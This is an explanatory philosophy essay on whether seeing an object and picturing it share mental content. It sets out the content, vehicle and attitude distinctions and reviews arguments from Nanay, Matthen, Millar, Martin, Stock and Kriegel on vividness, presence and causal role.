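# Can perception and imagery carry the same mental content, and what follows for animals and neural networks?

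## What are content, vehicle and attitude?

Mental imagery is perception-like representation that present sensory input does not directly cause, as when people picture a face with their eyes shut or have a tune running through their head. Philosophers since Aristotle have compared imagery with perception, and they still disagree about whether seeing a thing and picturing it represent the same thing in two ways or represent different things. The disagreement belongs to the theory of mental representation, which explains thought and behaviour by inner states that stand for other things, roughly as a map stands for a region.

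A woman sees a red cup on a table, then shuts her eyes and pictures it. Light from the cup drives the seeing but not the picturing. She can check the handle for a crack while she looks, but can only remember or guess once her eyes are shut. Still, it is natural to say that she has the same thing in mind both times, a red cup on a table. "The same thing" is ambiguous here, and philosophers use the terms "content", "vehicle" and "attitude" to make it more precise.

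### Content and reference

The content of a state is what it represents, or how things must be for the state to be accurate. The woman's perception is accurate if there is a red cup on the table, and inaccurate if the cup is white and a hidden red lamp is shining on it. Images can be accurate or inaccurate in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* gives an image of George Washington with dreadlocks as an example of an inaccurate one.

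The definition of content needs accuracy only to specify what an image is an image of. Accuracy may still seem the wrong standard for imagery, since people who picture things are often not trying to get anything right. In *Imaginative Attitudes*, Peter Langland-Hassan complains that the ordinary account of when a sensory imagining is correct has no link to when it is useful for action or inference. Suppose the woman pictures the cup on a high shelf to see whether it would fit. She may learn what she wanted to know, even though no cup is on the shelf and her image is inaccurate by the ordinary account. This is a reason not to measure success in imagining by accuracy, but a weaker reason not to use accuracy to specify what an image is of.

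Reference is narrower than content. It is the particular thing or kind in the world that a mental state is about. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief that *a* is *F* is about *a* and has the content that *a* is *F*. So the belief that the cup is red and the belief that the cup is chipped have the same reference but different contents. Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong and does not believe that Clark Kent is, although both names refer to the same man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* uses this example to argue that what she believes must depend on something besides reference.

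In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023) use "content" to mean what a representation refers to, and say that departing from the older, accuracy-based usage does not affect their argument. The difference can matter for imagery. Suppose someone swaps the cup for a perfect replica while the woman's eyes are shut. Her image fits both cups equally well. If she is still picturing the original, something other than the look of the image must make it so, perhaps her intention or the image's causal history.

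### Attitude and causal role

An attitude is the way someone holds a content. The woman may believe that there is a red cup on the table, her husband may hope that there is, and a guest may fear that there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the person, A the attitude and P a sentence expressing the content.

The standard examples of attitudes include belief, desire, hope and intention. Counting perceiving and imagining as attitudes stretches the term a little, because people see cups as well as seeing *that* there are cups. The broader use is worthwhile because it lets us ask whether seeing and picturing can share the same content and differ in attitude, as believing and hoping can.

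A common view is that a state's causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects, makes it a belief rather than a hope. On this view, a person believes that P when she has a representation of P that plays a "belief-like" role, which means that she can use it to draw inferences and work out how to get what she wants. Philosophers sometimes say, metaphorically, that the representation is in her "belief box".

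An experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie (1994), described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011), shows how two attitudes, belief and imagination, can share part of a causal role. Leslie invited children to a pretend tea party with empty cups. When the children saw that one cup had tipped over, they imagined that it was empty and that the others were still full. Someone who believed there was tea in the cups would have made the same inference, but would also have expected the actual table to be wet, which children playing such a game do not. Some philosophers instead distinguish belief from imagination by a norm, which is that beliefs, unlike imaginings, are supposed to be true.

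### Vehicle and format

A vehicle is the physical state that carries a content. For a written sentence it is ink on paper, for a brain it is presumably a pattern of firing neurons, and for an artificial neural network it is a pattern of activations, the numerical states of the network's units while it processes an input. Frances Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, describes the vehicle as a physical state or structure with causal powers that produces behaviour.

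A vehicle includes only those physical properties of the carrier to which the system using it is sensitive. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani point out that the printed shapes and colours on a paper map belong to the vehicle but the type of paper does not; in a brain, firing rates probably belong to it but the smell of the neurons does not. Two physically different states can therefore be the same vehicle if the mechanisms that use them treat them alike. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* calls such states different *realizers* of one vehicle.

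The distinction makes vehicles hard to count. In one experiment, researchers showed a face to one of each subject's eyes and a colour-cancelling stimulus to the other, and subjects reported only a uniform field of colour. The fusiform face area, a region of cortex that responds to faces, was still active, though less so than when subjects consciously saw the face. The philosopher Robert Rupert thinks the stronger response consists of more active representations, each a distinct vehicle. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* replies that he gives no reason to think that any mechanism in the brain responds differently to each of these supposed vehicles, so they may just be several realizers of one vehicle. This reply seems right, so the amount of activity in a brain scan does not, on its own, show how many vehicles there are.

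A vehicle does not need to have the properties it represents, and the philosopher S. L. Hurley warned against assuming that it does. For example, the neural pattern that represents a red cup does not need to be red or cup-shaped.

Format is the way a vehicle encodes its content. Many parts of a picture of a red cup on a table represent parts of the scene, such as the handle or a table leg, but few parts of the sentence "there is a red cup on the table" do. Format affects what a system can easily do with what it represents. Female baboons keep track of dominance relations within and between families, and seem surprised when experimenters play calls that suggest a low-ranking female has challenged a higher one. Elisabeth Camp (2009), whose proposal Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani discuss, suggested that baboons represent these ranks in something like a tree diagram. If one animal is moved in a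 tree, all its relations to the others change at once, whereas in a list of sentences each relation would have to be corrected separately. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani distrust analogies with pictures and sentences, because nobody inside the head is looking at a diagram. They prefer to define formats by the operations that a system can perform on its vehicles.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* allows that a picture and a sentence may both represent the same thing, such as a red apple on a green table. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani doubt that a photograph of a face has exactly the same content as a verbal description of it. These positions are close, because a picture and a sentence can share part of their content without sharing all of it. A picture of a red cup normally fixes the shade of red and the angle of the handle, while the sentence "the cup is red" leaves both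 open. Anyone who claims that perception and imagery share content should also say how much they share.

### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether the woman is in the same state before and after she shuts her eyes may be asking whether her two states have the same content, the same kind of vehicle, or the same attitude. In some cases, these questions have different answers.

| Pair | Same content? | Same kind of vehicle? | Same attitude? |
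|---|---|---|---|
| Believing that there is a red cup on the table; hoping that there is | Yes | Open | No |
| "There is a red cup on the table" in ink; the same sentence in sound | Yes | No | A sentence has none of its own |
| Picturing the original cup; picturing the replica with an exactly similar image | No, if reference is part of content | Yes, as far as the image goes | Yes |
| Seeing the cup; picturing it | Disputed | A matter for experiment | No |

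The entry in the top row is "open" because having the same content does not guarantee that a belief and a hope use the same type of inner sentence. They do if belief and hope draw on a common stock of such sentences.

The bottom row is easy to misdescribe. People sometimes sum up the cup case by calling perception and imagery "different vehicles" for one content. They are right if they mean that seeing and picturing are different kinds of mental state, since the two have different causes and effects. But if they mean that the physical carriers differ, they are making a claim about the brain, which can't be established by reflecting on what it is like to picture a cup. When the woman shuts her eyes and pictures the cup, her visual cortex might return to much the same pattern as before, or her brain might carry the content in some other way. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science,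 perception and imagery share brain regions and networks, but researchers still debate how far the overlap extends. Even a complete overlap of regions would leave the question open, because one region can hold many different patterns.

### Picturing, supposing and being conscious

The instruction "imagine that there is a red cup on the table" is ambiguous too. The woman might picture the cup, or she might merely suppose that there is one and reason that, if so, somebody has been in the kitchen. Supposing this requires no image and no particular shade of red. Dustin Stokes, in *Mental imagery and fiction*, illustrates the contrast with Socrates drinking the hemlock. One can picture the goblet and the followers standing around, or just imagine that the event took place. Stokes describes these as an imagistic and a sentential vehicle, which may share one content. He uses "vehicle" to cover what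 "format" covers above, which is another reason to ask what people mean when they say that two vehicles differ.

Having an image also does not determine the attitude. Neil Van Leeuwen distinguishes imagining as an attitude from imagining as the use of imagery, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts in its entry on imagination. Someone who reads that a college is on fire can believe the report and picture the flames at the same time. Likewise, the woman may be sure that the cup is still on the table while she pictures it. Her picturing differs from her earlier seeing in that the cup does not seem to her to be there before her eyes, and she can call up the same image even when she knows the cup has been smashed.

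Philosophers disagree about whether supposition is a form of imagination. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft think it is, while Magdalena Balcerak Jackson thinks that to suppose something is merely to accept it for the sake of reasoning. The cup case does not depend on who is right. Seeing is better compared with picturing, because both are sensory, than with supposing, which would probably change the format along with the attitude.

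The woman is conscious of the cup on both occasions, but representing something does not require being conscious of it. People with blindsight are not aware of what is in front of them, yet it systematically influences what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imagery argues that if perception can be unconscious, imagery can be too, since imagery is perceptual representation with a different trigger. That argument defines imagery by its causes. Francis Galton and other early psychologists who studied imagery defined it by how it feels, which makes unconscious imagery a contradiction. Some people with aphantasia, who report little or no conscious imagery, seem to have unconscious imagery, but the condition takes several forms and researchers disagree about how to interpret the results.

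### From vehicles to contents

These distinctions matter for animals and artificial neural networks because an observer who records a rat's neurons or a network's activations sees only the vehicles and must infer their contents.

The inference has two steps, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats separately. The first is to decide whether an inner state is a representation at all, and the second is to decide what its content is if it is one. For example, place cells are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Many researchers think their activity represents places rather than, say, days of the week, and they would like a principled reason for saying so.

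Egan doubts that there is any deep fact about what content a neural state has. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she argues that the same kind of neural state might have had a different content or none, and that theorists attribute contents to help explain things. A frog's prey-detecting state correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things, and theorists may pick whichever suits their question. A reader of her summary objected that calling something a prey-catching mechanism is already an interpretation. Egan answered that scientists may use content to describe the capacity they want to explain, but that their explanation need not mention content. If she is right, whether seeing and picturing the cup share a content depends partly on what the person asking wants to explain, so a recording of the woman's brain could not settle it alone.

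## Why think that seeing and imagining an object share one content?

Even if theorists have some freedom in attributing contents, as Egan thinks, they need a reason to attribute the same content to two states. In the case of the red cup, one can put the reasons in four premises:

1. Seeing the cup and picturing it are alike as experiences.
2. The best explanation of the likeness is that the two states have the same content.
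3. A later sight of the cup can match, or fail to match, what the woman pictured, so her picturing must have represented the cup as being some way.
4. Seeing and picturing have different causes and effects, but this difference does not by itself change the content, just as a belief and a hope can have the same content.

The conclusion is that seeing and picturing an object can share one content and differ in attitude. The premises support this but don't entail it. The support comes mostly from the likeness between seeing and picturing and from the claim that content explains this likeness, since the point about belief and hope only removes an objection.

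### Likeness and matching

The best-known evidence that seeing and visualising are alike is an experiment that the psychologist C. W. Perky published in 1910. Perky asked people to look at a white wall and visualise various objects, while barely visible pictures of those objects appeared on the wall without their knowledge. They thought they were visualising the objects when they were seeing the pictures. According to Bence Nanay's book *Mental Imagery* (2023), the standard interpretation is that people could confuse the two states only if the states felt very similar. The philosopher Robert Hopkins has criticised this interpretation. Since the pictures were so faint, the experiment shows at most that visualising something is like seeing it dimly.

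Boyd Millar (2025), in *The Argument from Imagination*, collects other evidence, much of it contrasting imagery with thought. Nobody can see or visualise a shape that is both triangular and circular, though anyone can think about one. People judge a vertical line to be longer than a horizontal line of equal length, and by the same amount, whether they see the lines or visualise them. In another experiment, researchers showed a different image to each eye, so that one image or the other dominated what the subject saw. Seeing or visualising one of the images beforehand made it more likely to dominate. These results concern the effects of imagery, and they bear on how it feels only if the feeling and the effects go together. But they fit what people say about their own imagery, and the premise seems true of people who have conscious imagery, though it doesn't cover people with aphantasia who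 have none.

The matching premise looks easier. If the woman pictures the cup with its handle on the left, then opens her eyes and sees the handle on the right, she can tell that the cup is not as she pictured it. Yet Mohan Matthen, in *Image Content*, denies that a merely imagined scene can turn out to be true. Charles Siewert had suggested that if someone imagines a unicorn and one exactly like it happens to exist, the imagining could be true. Matthen thinks this is a mistake, because nothing in the imagining presented it as an image of that unicorn or of any other actual creature. But he allows us to ask whether any given situation is of the type an image depicts, and the premise needs only this kind of fit.

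A more serious weakness is that what someone sees can also match or contradict a sentence. If the woman's husband tells her that the handle is on the left, she can open her eyes and find that he was wrong. So matching shows that picturing has a content that seeing can confirm or contradict, but not that picturing and seeing have the same content.

The comparison with belief and hope shows that two states can differ in causal role and still share the same content, but not that this holds for every difference in causal role. On many theories of representation, what a state is about depends partly on what causes it. When the woman sees a cup, light from that particular cup causes her experience, but she can picture a cup without any cup causing her experience in that way.

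### Content as properties attributed to a scene

If content is to explain why seeing and picturing are alike, a mere belief should not be able to share it. The woman can believe that there is a red cup on the table without forming an image, and believing this is not much like seeing it. Nanay raises this difficulty for philosophers who treat the content of perception as a proposition, though he does not think it decisive. He prefers to treat content as the attribution of properties to things. When the woman looks at the table, her perception attributes redness, a shape and a position to what she sees. When she pictures the scene, her imagery attributes properties to the parts of the imagined scene, and its content is the sum of those properties.

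These properties can be more or less specific. Being scarlet is one way of being red, and being red is one way of being coloured. Philosophers call the more specific property a "determinate" of the more general one, and the more general one its "determinable", so red is a determinate of coloured and a determinable of scarlet. A property with no more specific versions, such as, perhaps, an exact shade of scarlet, is a "super-determinate".

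On Nanay's account, when we attend to a property, we represent it more determinately, or at least try to. While he ignores the telephone in his office, his perception may represent it only as light-coloured, or as having some colour or other. When he attends to its colour, his perception represents a particular shade. He can shift his attention this way without moving his eyes. Attention can also fail, as when someone attends to an object at the edge of the visual field and still can't make it out. The same is true of imagery. A person who visualises the bathroom of a childhood home can attend to the shape of the sink and then to the colour of the taps, and the image changes accordingly. Someone who tries to picture the colour of their first credit card may fail however hard they attend, because they have forgotten it.

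According to Nanay, the remaining difference between seeing and imagining is where the extra determinacy comes from. If he attends to a curtain in a window across the street, sensory stimulation supplies its exact shade. If he visualises the house he grew up in and attends to a curtain in one of its windows, the shade comes from his memories, or what he takes to be memories, or from his beliefs and expectations. The two contents therefore have the same structure but change in different ways as his attention moves.

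Nanay rejects the simpler view that images are just vaguer than perceptions. Peripheral vision represents very little detail, while flashbacks to traumatic events and the images of people with unusually vivid imagery can be very detailed. He also thinks his account makes sense of mixed cases. In later versions of Perky's experiment, experimenters projected one thing and asked people to visualise another, and the subjects' experience combined the two. Such combinations are easier to understand if perception and imagery attribute properties in the same way, so that stimulation can supply some of the detail and memory the rest.

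In *Representationalism and the Determinacy of Visual Content*, Bronner argues that the existing arguments that attention changes determinacy are inconclusive when attention shifts without eye movement. If he is right, Nanay has less support for his claim about how the two contents change. Some of the contrast remains, however, because the woman can also move her eyes. When she looks straight at the handle, she gets more detail from the cup itself, but when she "looks" at the handle in her image, she has to get it from somewhere else.

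Nanay also defines imagery as a kind of perceptual representation. Shepherd argues in *The nature of mental imagery* that this definition establishes much less than Nanay needs. For example, it leaves open what format images have and how complex their structure is. It also leaves open what images represent, so the claim that imagery and perception share content needs separate evidence.

### What is represented, and how

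Millar objects directly to explaining the likeness between seeing and visualising by shared content. Suppose that in poor light you can make out only a small black dot in front of you. You close your eyes and visualise the dot just as it looked, and when the image fades you simply think that there is a small black dot in front of you. Millar stipulates that all three states represent exactly the same details. Seeing and visualising the dot are still alike in a way that the thought is not. He concludes that this likeness must lie in *how* they represent the dot.

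Millar's own proposal is the sensory vehicle theory. When people think in inner speech, they use words to think about things without thinking about the words. Millar suggests that people use sensory qualities in a similar way, and that seeing and visualising both represent redness through a quality of experience he calls "phenomenal redness". Such qualities are the vehicles in his theory. He uses "vehicle" more widely than usual, since he leaves open whether these qualities are physical. On his theory, a seen thing seems present because perceiving also includes a sense, absent from imagining, that the experience comes from outside.

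The theory does not show that the conclusion of the shared content argument is false, and Millar's example even assumes that the seeing and the visualising represent the same things. But if he is right, the likeness between them is not evidence that they share content, because two states could use the same sensory qualities whether or not their contents were the same. Nanay might answer that thoughts do not attribute properties in the way perceptions do, and he does say that the way imagery attributes properties matters to the likeness. That answer brings him closer to Millar, since it explains the likeness partly by how the two states represent things, and not only by what they represent. It seems best to concede that shared content explains only part of the likeness, namely why picturing a red cup is more like seeing a red cup than like seeing a green one.

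Thompson (2007), in *Representationalism and the phenomenology of mental imagery*, reaches a similar position from the work of Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view. On the Husserlian account, someone who visualises a bottle of wine is simulating, or mentally re-enacting, the perception of a bottle. They have the bottle itself in mind, rather than a mental picture of it. Thompson accepts that seeing and visualising the bottle may attribute exactly the same properties to it. But the visualised bottle appears as absent, and the person is implicitly aware of visualising it, often with effort, rather than seeing it. Thompson uses these differences to argue against the view that content completely determines what an experience is like. They are compatible with shared content, provided that the shared part is limited to the properties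 attributed to the object. Thompson counts the bottle's apparent absence as a difference in another kind of content.

### One image in perception, memory and anticipation

Matthen argues for shared content differently, by asking what an image can express. He analyses an image's content into items of the form <*S*, *F*, *L*>, where *S* is a kind of object, *F* a feature and *L* a location relative to a point of view. The content of an image of the cup on the table might include the item <solid object, red, slightly left of centre>. Images can express only what can be built from such items. There is no image, for instance, of all tigers being striped, or of its being five minutes ago. An image can show one thing to the left of another, but not that either is in London.

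Now compare standing in the rain, remembering standing in the rain and imagining it. Matthen holds that these states involve similar images, and he generalises this into a Shared Content Principle. Whatever arrangement of features a person can perceive could also be the image content of a recollection or an imagining. He then argues as follows:

1. A perception with a certain image content tells the perceiver that the scene around her now is of the type that the image depicts.
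2. A memory or an imagining with the same image content does not tell her this.
3. So something other than the image content of the perception tells her this.

These states therefore use one image in different ways. Perception applies it to the here and now. Recollection applies it to a past situation the person was in, and anticipation to a future one. Mere imagining does not apply it to anything. This adds to the comparison with belief and hope by identifying what varies while the image stays the same. It also helps explain when an image's match with the world matters. If the woman pictures the cup as she expects to find it when she opens the cupboard, her anticipation can be accurate or inaccurate, but an idle image of the same cup would be neither.

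Matthen's argument depends mostly on the Shared Content Principle, which he supports rather briefly. He says that the three states in the rain involve similar images of similar scenes and "as such, they share content", inferring sameness from similarity. His own examples suggest some caution. One can visualise the Eiffel Tower next to the Tokyo Tower without imagining any particular distance between them, whereas everything in a visual perception has some position relative to everything else. Matthen counts the visualised towers as two images at once. He also allows that a tune running through one's head may lack the direction and distance of a heard tune. Perhaps an image can include everything that a perception does, but many images include less.

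### The suitcase and the cat

People also seem to imagine more than their mental images show. Christopher Peacocke compares imagining a suitcase with imagining a suitcase that has a cat completely hidden behind it. The same image seems to work for both. Michael Martin makes a similar point about visualising red apples, perfect wax replicas of apples, or apple skins with the insides hollowed out. The multiple use thesis is the claim that a single image can serve in several imaginings with different contents. Its defenders usually think the image supplies part of the content and a further mental act, such as supposing that there is a cat, adds the rest.

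Someone who looks at a suitcase with a cat behind it, without knowing the cat is there, neither sees nor represents the cat. If images have the same content as perceptions, an image of the suitcase should not represent the cat either. When someone imagines a cat hidden behind a suitcase, something other than the image must represent the cat. On this view, seeing and imagining share the content of the image, which may be only part of what the person imagines.

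In *Mental images, imagining, and the 'Multiple Use Thesis'*, Kathleen Stock points out that most philosophers simply assume the thesis. She argues instead that an image with a given total content can serve in only one type of imagining, and that this imagining has exactly the content of the image. On her view, if someone imagines a suitcase with a hidden cat, their image differs in content from an image of a suitcase alone.

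Stock also argues that, on the multiple use thesis, the same image could serve for imagining a suitcase and for imagining a mere hallucination of one. If so, the image can't represent a suitcase, since the second scenario doesn't contain one. If we allow enough uses, the image can represent only coloured shapes. She also criticises Bernard Williams's version of the thesis. Williams thought that one could imagine an empty bath by forming an image of a woman in a bath and ignoring the woman. Stock replies that someone who tries to imagine an empty bath and forms that image has failed to do what she intended.

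Her reply to Williams is convincing, but the suitcase example is harder for her, because hiding the cat doesn't change how anything looks. In *Imaginative Content*, Paul Noordhof defends the multiple use thesis against her objections. He treats it as one of the facts that a theory of imagery must accommodate, along with the point of view from which we imagine things and the likeness between imagining and perceiving. But he does not conclude that imagining and perceiving have exactly the same content. He thinks that imagery involves reduced representations, and that it lacks commitment to reality because of a further difference in what it represents, which concerns the absence of a certain kind of cause. So one can accept the multiple use thesis and still hold that the contents of seeing and picturing only overlap.

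### Picturing an experience, and seeing without content

Martin thinks the two states have different objects. According to his dependency thesis, to picture a cup is to imagine an *experience* of a cup, so the woman's perception is about the cup and her image is about a perception of it. This would explain why people always picture things from some angle, since they always see things that way. It would also block the shared content argument, because a state that represents a cup has a different content from one that represents an experience.

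The replies vary in strength. Nanay objects that people's eyes move in much the same way when visualising a scene as when seeing it, which he finds hard to explain if the two states have differently structured contents. This is not very persuasive, because a person who imagines looking at something might well move their eyes as if they were looking, and Nanay reports that the eyes follow an imagined moving object less smoothly than a real one. Matthen observes that you can picture how you would look from behind with a different haircut without imagining that you are the one looking. Martin could answer that you are imagining an experience without imagining whose it is.

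Millar has a better objection. If you believe that you saw a famous painting ten years ago, your belief represents an experience, but having the belief is nothing like seeing the painting. So representing an experience does not explain why picturing is like seeing, a gap that Martin acknowledges. Dan Cavedon-Taylor, in *Pulling the Plug on Perceptualism*, also argues that the dependency thesis is wrong about the aim and accuracy conditions of projected imagery, which is imagery that people place within the scene they are looking at. Someone who pictures a sofa against a bare wall, for instance, usually wants to know about the sofa and the wall and has no special interest in experiences of them. Even if Martin is right, the cup is still part of what the woman imagines, because she is imagining an experience *of a red cup*.

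Cavedon-Taylor also rejects the view that images are themselves perceptual states. If they were, he argues, someone who developed aphantasia, the inability to form images, after a brain injury would have lost some of their perception. But aphantasia is not a perceptual disorder, and the psychologists who study it do not treat it as one. Nanay can reply that he reserves "perception" for states that sensory input directly triggers, and the patient still has those. In any case, the objection is about how to classify imagery, and different kinds of state can share a content, as a belief and a hope can.

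Naive realists deny that seeing is a matter of representing anything. They hold that when the woman sees the cup, she is directly aware of it, and the cup itself is part of her experience. When she pictures a cup, no cup is part of her experience. On this view, seeing has no content, so it cannot share one with imagining.

Defenders of content often reply that hallucinations can seem just as real as perceptions although nothing is there. Nanay (2016) argues in *Hallucination as Mental Imagery* that hallucination is a form of imagery. If imagery has something substantial in common with perception, then hallucination does too. Many naive realists disagree, holding that hallucinating and perceiving are fundamentally different. Millar asks naive realists who treat hallucinations as imagery to explain why some images seem present and others do not, and Nanay needs to explain this too. Matthen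 instead argues from his Shared Content Principle that since an imagining keeps its image content when its object does not exist, a perception with the same image content could keep it too. But a naive realist will deny the principle because it assumes that perceptions have image content.

This disagreement is unlikely to end soon, but the case for shared content may not depend on resolving it. As Nanay points out, naive realists are making a claim about conscious experience. They can accept that the early stages of visual processing in the brain represent edges and colours, and that similar representations occur when people visualise. If so, the processes behind seeing and visualising can share content even if seeing itself has none.

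### The cup that does not exist

The hardest objection, which does not depend on naive realism, concerns particular objects. When the woman looks at the table, she sees a particular cup. Later she pictures a red cup with a gold rim, of a kind nobody has ever made, so there is no actual cup that she is picturing. If the content of her perception includes the particular cup she sees, then her perception and her image have different contents, and they would differ even if she pictured a cup that looked exactly like the one on the table.

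Nanay in effect accepts this. He says that perception and imagery attribute properties to very different things, because one of them is only imagined. But he claims that the properties are similar, that the two states attribute them in a similar way, and that this makes the contents similar. However, it is odd to speak of attributing redness to an imagined cup if there is no such cup. Stephen Müller, in *How to Visualize the Non-Existent*, warns against saying that there are objects of imagery of which it is true that there are no such objects. He begins with the idea that an image inherits its object from a perception that it corresponds to in the brain. But perceptions of a real apple and of a wax one would be very similar in the brain, so the image could have inherited either apple as its object. He concludes that images represent how things look. On this proposal, people visualise how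 unicorns look rather than unicorns themselves.

This removes the need for imaginary cups, but unicorns are still a difficulty. Nobody has seen anything that looks exactly like a unicorn, so the image can't have inherited its whole look from one actual perception. Perhaps people assemble it from the looks of horses and horns. Matthen's account fits well with Müller's, since both hold that an image never represents a particular individual. Matthen says that perception can be about a particular cup because the visual system also locates the cup relative to the perceiver, so that she can attend to it and reach for it, and that this information is not part of the image. It is then a separate question how an image comes to be of one particular thing, as it seems to be when people picture a friend.

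Seeing a cup and picturing a cup can still attribute the same properties, or nearly the same, in the same arrangement and from the same point of view, whether or not they attribute them to the same thing. This weaker claim is enough for matching, because the woman might see a gold-rimmed cup in a shop and find that it looks just as she had pictured it. It also explains as much of the likeness between seeing and picturing as content can, since both that likeness and the similarity in content are matters of degree. If she pictures the cup she has just seen, and her memory or intention ties the image to that cup, the two states may also refer to the same cup. If she makes the cup up, their contents can only be similar.

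## If the content is the same, what makes seeing and imagining different?

Suppose the woman pictures the red cup just as she saw it, in the same shade and with the handle at the same angle. She will hardly ever wonder whether she is seeing it or picturing it. If the two states have the same content, they must differ in some other way. Philosophers have suggested that they differ in how vivid the experience is, in whether the object feels really there, in the person's attitude toward the content, or in the state's causes and effects. Psychologists have found ways to make people confuse seeing and picturing, and their experiments bear on which suggestion is right.

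### Vividness

David Hume held that images are faint copies of perceptions, so seeing and picturing differ only in degree. In the *Treatise* he says that an idea we believe feels different from one we merely make up. He calls the difference "a superior force, or vivacity, or solidity", then adds firmness and steadiness, which may suggest he was unsure what varied.

Kriegel, in *Perception and imagination*, collects objections to this view, several of them from Jean-Paul Sartre. If imagining a sound were just hearing it weakly, an imagined cannon blast a metre away ought to pass for a faint real noise, like the barely audible creak of a piece of furniture, but it doesn't. Alex Byrne makes a similar point about pictures. If Hume were right, a picture of a strawberry could be so blurred, dim or washed out that looking at it was exactly like visualising a strawberry. But however degraded the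 picture is, looking at it is still plainly seeing.

A Humean can reply that images are faint in a way of their own. Martinis (2024), in *Defending (Perceptual) Attitudes*, discusses a proposal of this kind by David Bourget. Bourget argues that in good conditions people see precise colours, which they can memorise and recognise later. They can't do this with colours they merely imagine, so he concludes that imagery must represent colours less precisely. Peripheral vision is poor too, but not in this way. Martinis objects that hallucinations may be as vivid as perceptions, although people presumably couldn't recognise a hallucinated shade again. The objection relies heavily on that assumption about recognition. But Bourget explains vividness by a difference in content, so his proposal doesn't help someone who thinks the content is the same.

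Hume may still be right that seeing is usually more vivid than picturing. If so, vividness could be a good clue to which one a person is doing, even if it isn't what makes a mental state one or the other.

### A feeling of presence

Matthen holds that an image's content leaves open whether the scene is actual, and he thinks that perception adds a feeling of presence. Gregory (2024) reports his example in *Perception, force, and content*. When Matthen looks down at his hands while typing, his visual state "makes it seem as if the keyboard is really there". Visualising a keyboard does not. He compares this with the difference between asserting something and supposing it. Someone who asserts that 2 + 2 = 4 presents it as true, while someone who supposes it for the sake of argument does not, though the content is the same. Philosophers call what the assertion adds its "force", and Matthen thinks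 that seeing has something like assertoric force, which visualising lacks.

Some philosophers have tried to explain the difference by a belief instead of a feeling. They thought that seeing and picturing feel the same, and that people work out which one they are doing from how well the experience fits with everything else. Sartre replied that people know at once, and don't reclassify an experience because it fits badly. If he believes that his friend Pierre is in America and then sees him on a Paris street, he wonders how Pierre got back so soon rather than concluding that he is having a mental image.

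Kriegel thinks that Sartre overlooked a better version of the belief view, on which seeing a thing comes with the belief that it is real. This would explain how people know whether they are seeing or imagining, since they need only know what they believe. But it implies that a creature incapable of such beliefs could not have perception as distinct from imagination. An account based on a feeling of presence avoids this consequence, because the feeling doesn't require propositional thought.

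It is hard to say what the feeling of presence is. Distant stars are a counterexample to the idea that an object feels present because it seems to be within reach, since people see stars without any sense that they could touch them. One response is that seeing a star is like seeing a picture, where the canvas feels present but the person depicted does not. It seems simpler to give up the connection with reaching and say that a star looks as if it is up there, whether or not anyone could get to it. But then "the cup feels present" says little more than "the cup seems really to be there", which is the fact that needed explaining. I think most people would agree that Matthen's answer describes the difference correctly, but it doesn't explain what produces it.

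### Attitudes with something to say about existence

According to Kriegel, seeing and imagining can have the same content but differ in the attitude itself. Believing that it is snowing represents this as true, and wanting it to snow represents it as good. Truth and goodness belong to the attitude and are not part of what the person believes or wants. Wanting ice cream, for example, is different from believing that ice cream is good. Kriegel marks this distinction with hyphens, writing that a desire "represents-as-good" its object. In the same way, he says, seeing a dog represents-as-existent the dog, and imagining a dog represents-as-non-existent the dog.

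On Matthen's account, imagining lacks something that seeing has, whereas on Kriegel's, imagining involves its own commitment that its object is unreal. Kriegel limits this claim to images people form on purpose. Remembering an event represents it as past, and images that come unbidden may involve no commitment about whether their objects exist.

An obvious objection is that people often picture things they know to exist. Kriegel answers that if he closes his eyes and pictures Barack Obama on the other side of his desk, the imagining itself presents this Obama as unreal, but a separate belief that Obama exists overrides it. He compares this to looking down from an aeroplane at houses that look tiny while knowing that they are not. The comparison works fairly well for Obama, since nobody is across the desk, but less well when the woman pictures the red cup on the table where she believes it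 to be. Her image may not present the cup as before her eyes, but nothing in it seems to present the cup as unreal. In a note, Kriegel mentions that imagining could also represent its object as possible. If it did only that, the objection would no longer apply, because everything actual is also possible.

A milder attitude faces a different objection, which Sartre took from Edmund Husserl's method of "bracketing". Someone who brackets her perception of a tree sets aside whether the tree is real and considers only how it looks. If seeing differs from imagining only in its commitment to the object's existence, the difference should vanish when she does this. But she can still tell the tree she sees from a centaur she imagines, so Sartre concluded that seeing and imagining must differ in something besides attitude. Kriegel replies that bracketing is a kind of pretence. A philosopher who stands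 on a railway line and brackets her perception of an approaching train will still jump out of the way.

This seems right, and it would be a good reply even if imagining took no stand on existence. But it also suggests another account of the difference. The reason to think she is still committed to the train's existence is that she is ready to jump, and seeing the train causes this readiness.

### Causal role

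On this account, the woman's state counts as seeing because light from the cup causes it and because it leads her to believe that a cup is there, to reach for it, and to look again if she is unsure about the handle. Picturing the cup has different causes and few of these effects. Kriegel allows that the deepest difference between perceiving and imagining may be of this kind, although his own subject is how they feel.

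The objection to this is that two states could have different causes and effects and still feel the same. The woman also doesn't have to watch what she does next to find out whether she is seeing the cup. Perhaps she can tell from how the state came about, because picturing feels like something she does and seeing feels like something that happens to her. But images sometimes come to mind without any effort, and people don't usually mistake those for perceptions either.

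Someone who distinguishes seeing from imagining by their causal roles can answer that the feeling of presence is one of the effects. The process in the woman's brain that makes a state available for reaching and for forming beliefs may also make the cup feel present and make her judge that she is seeing it. This answer is only an outline until someone finds that process.

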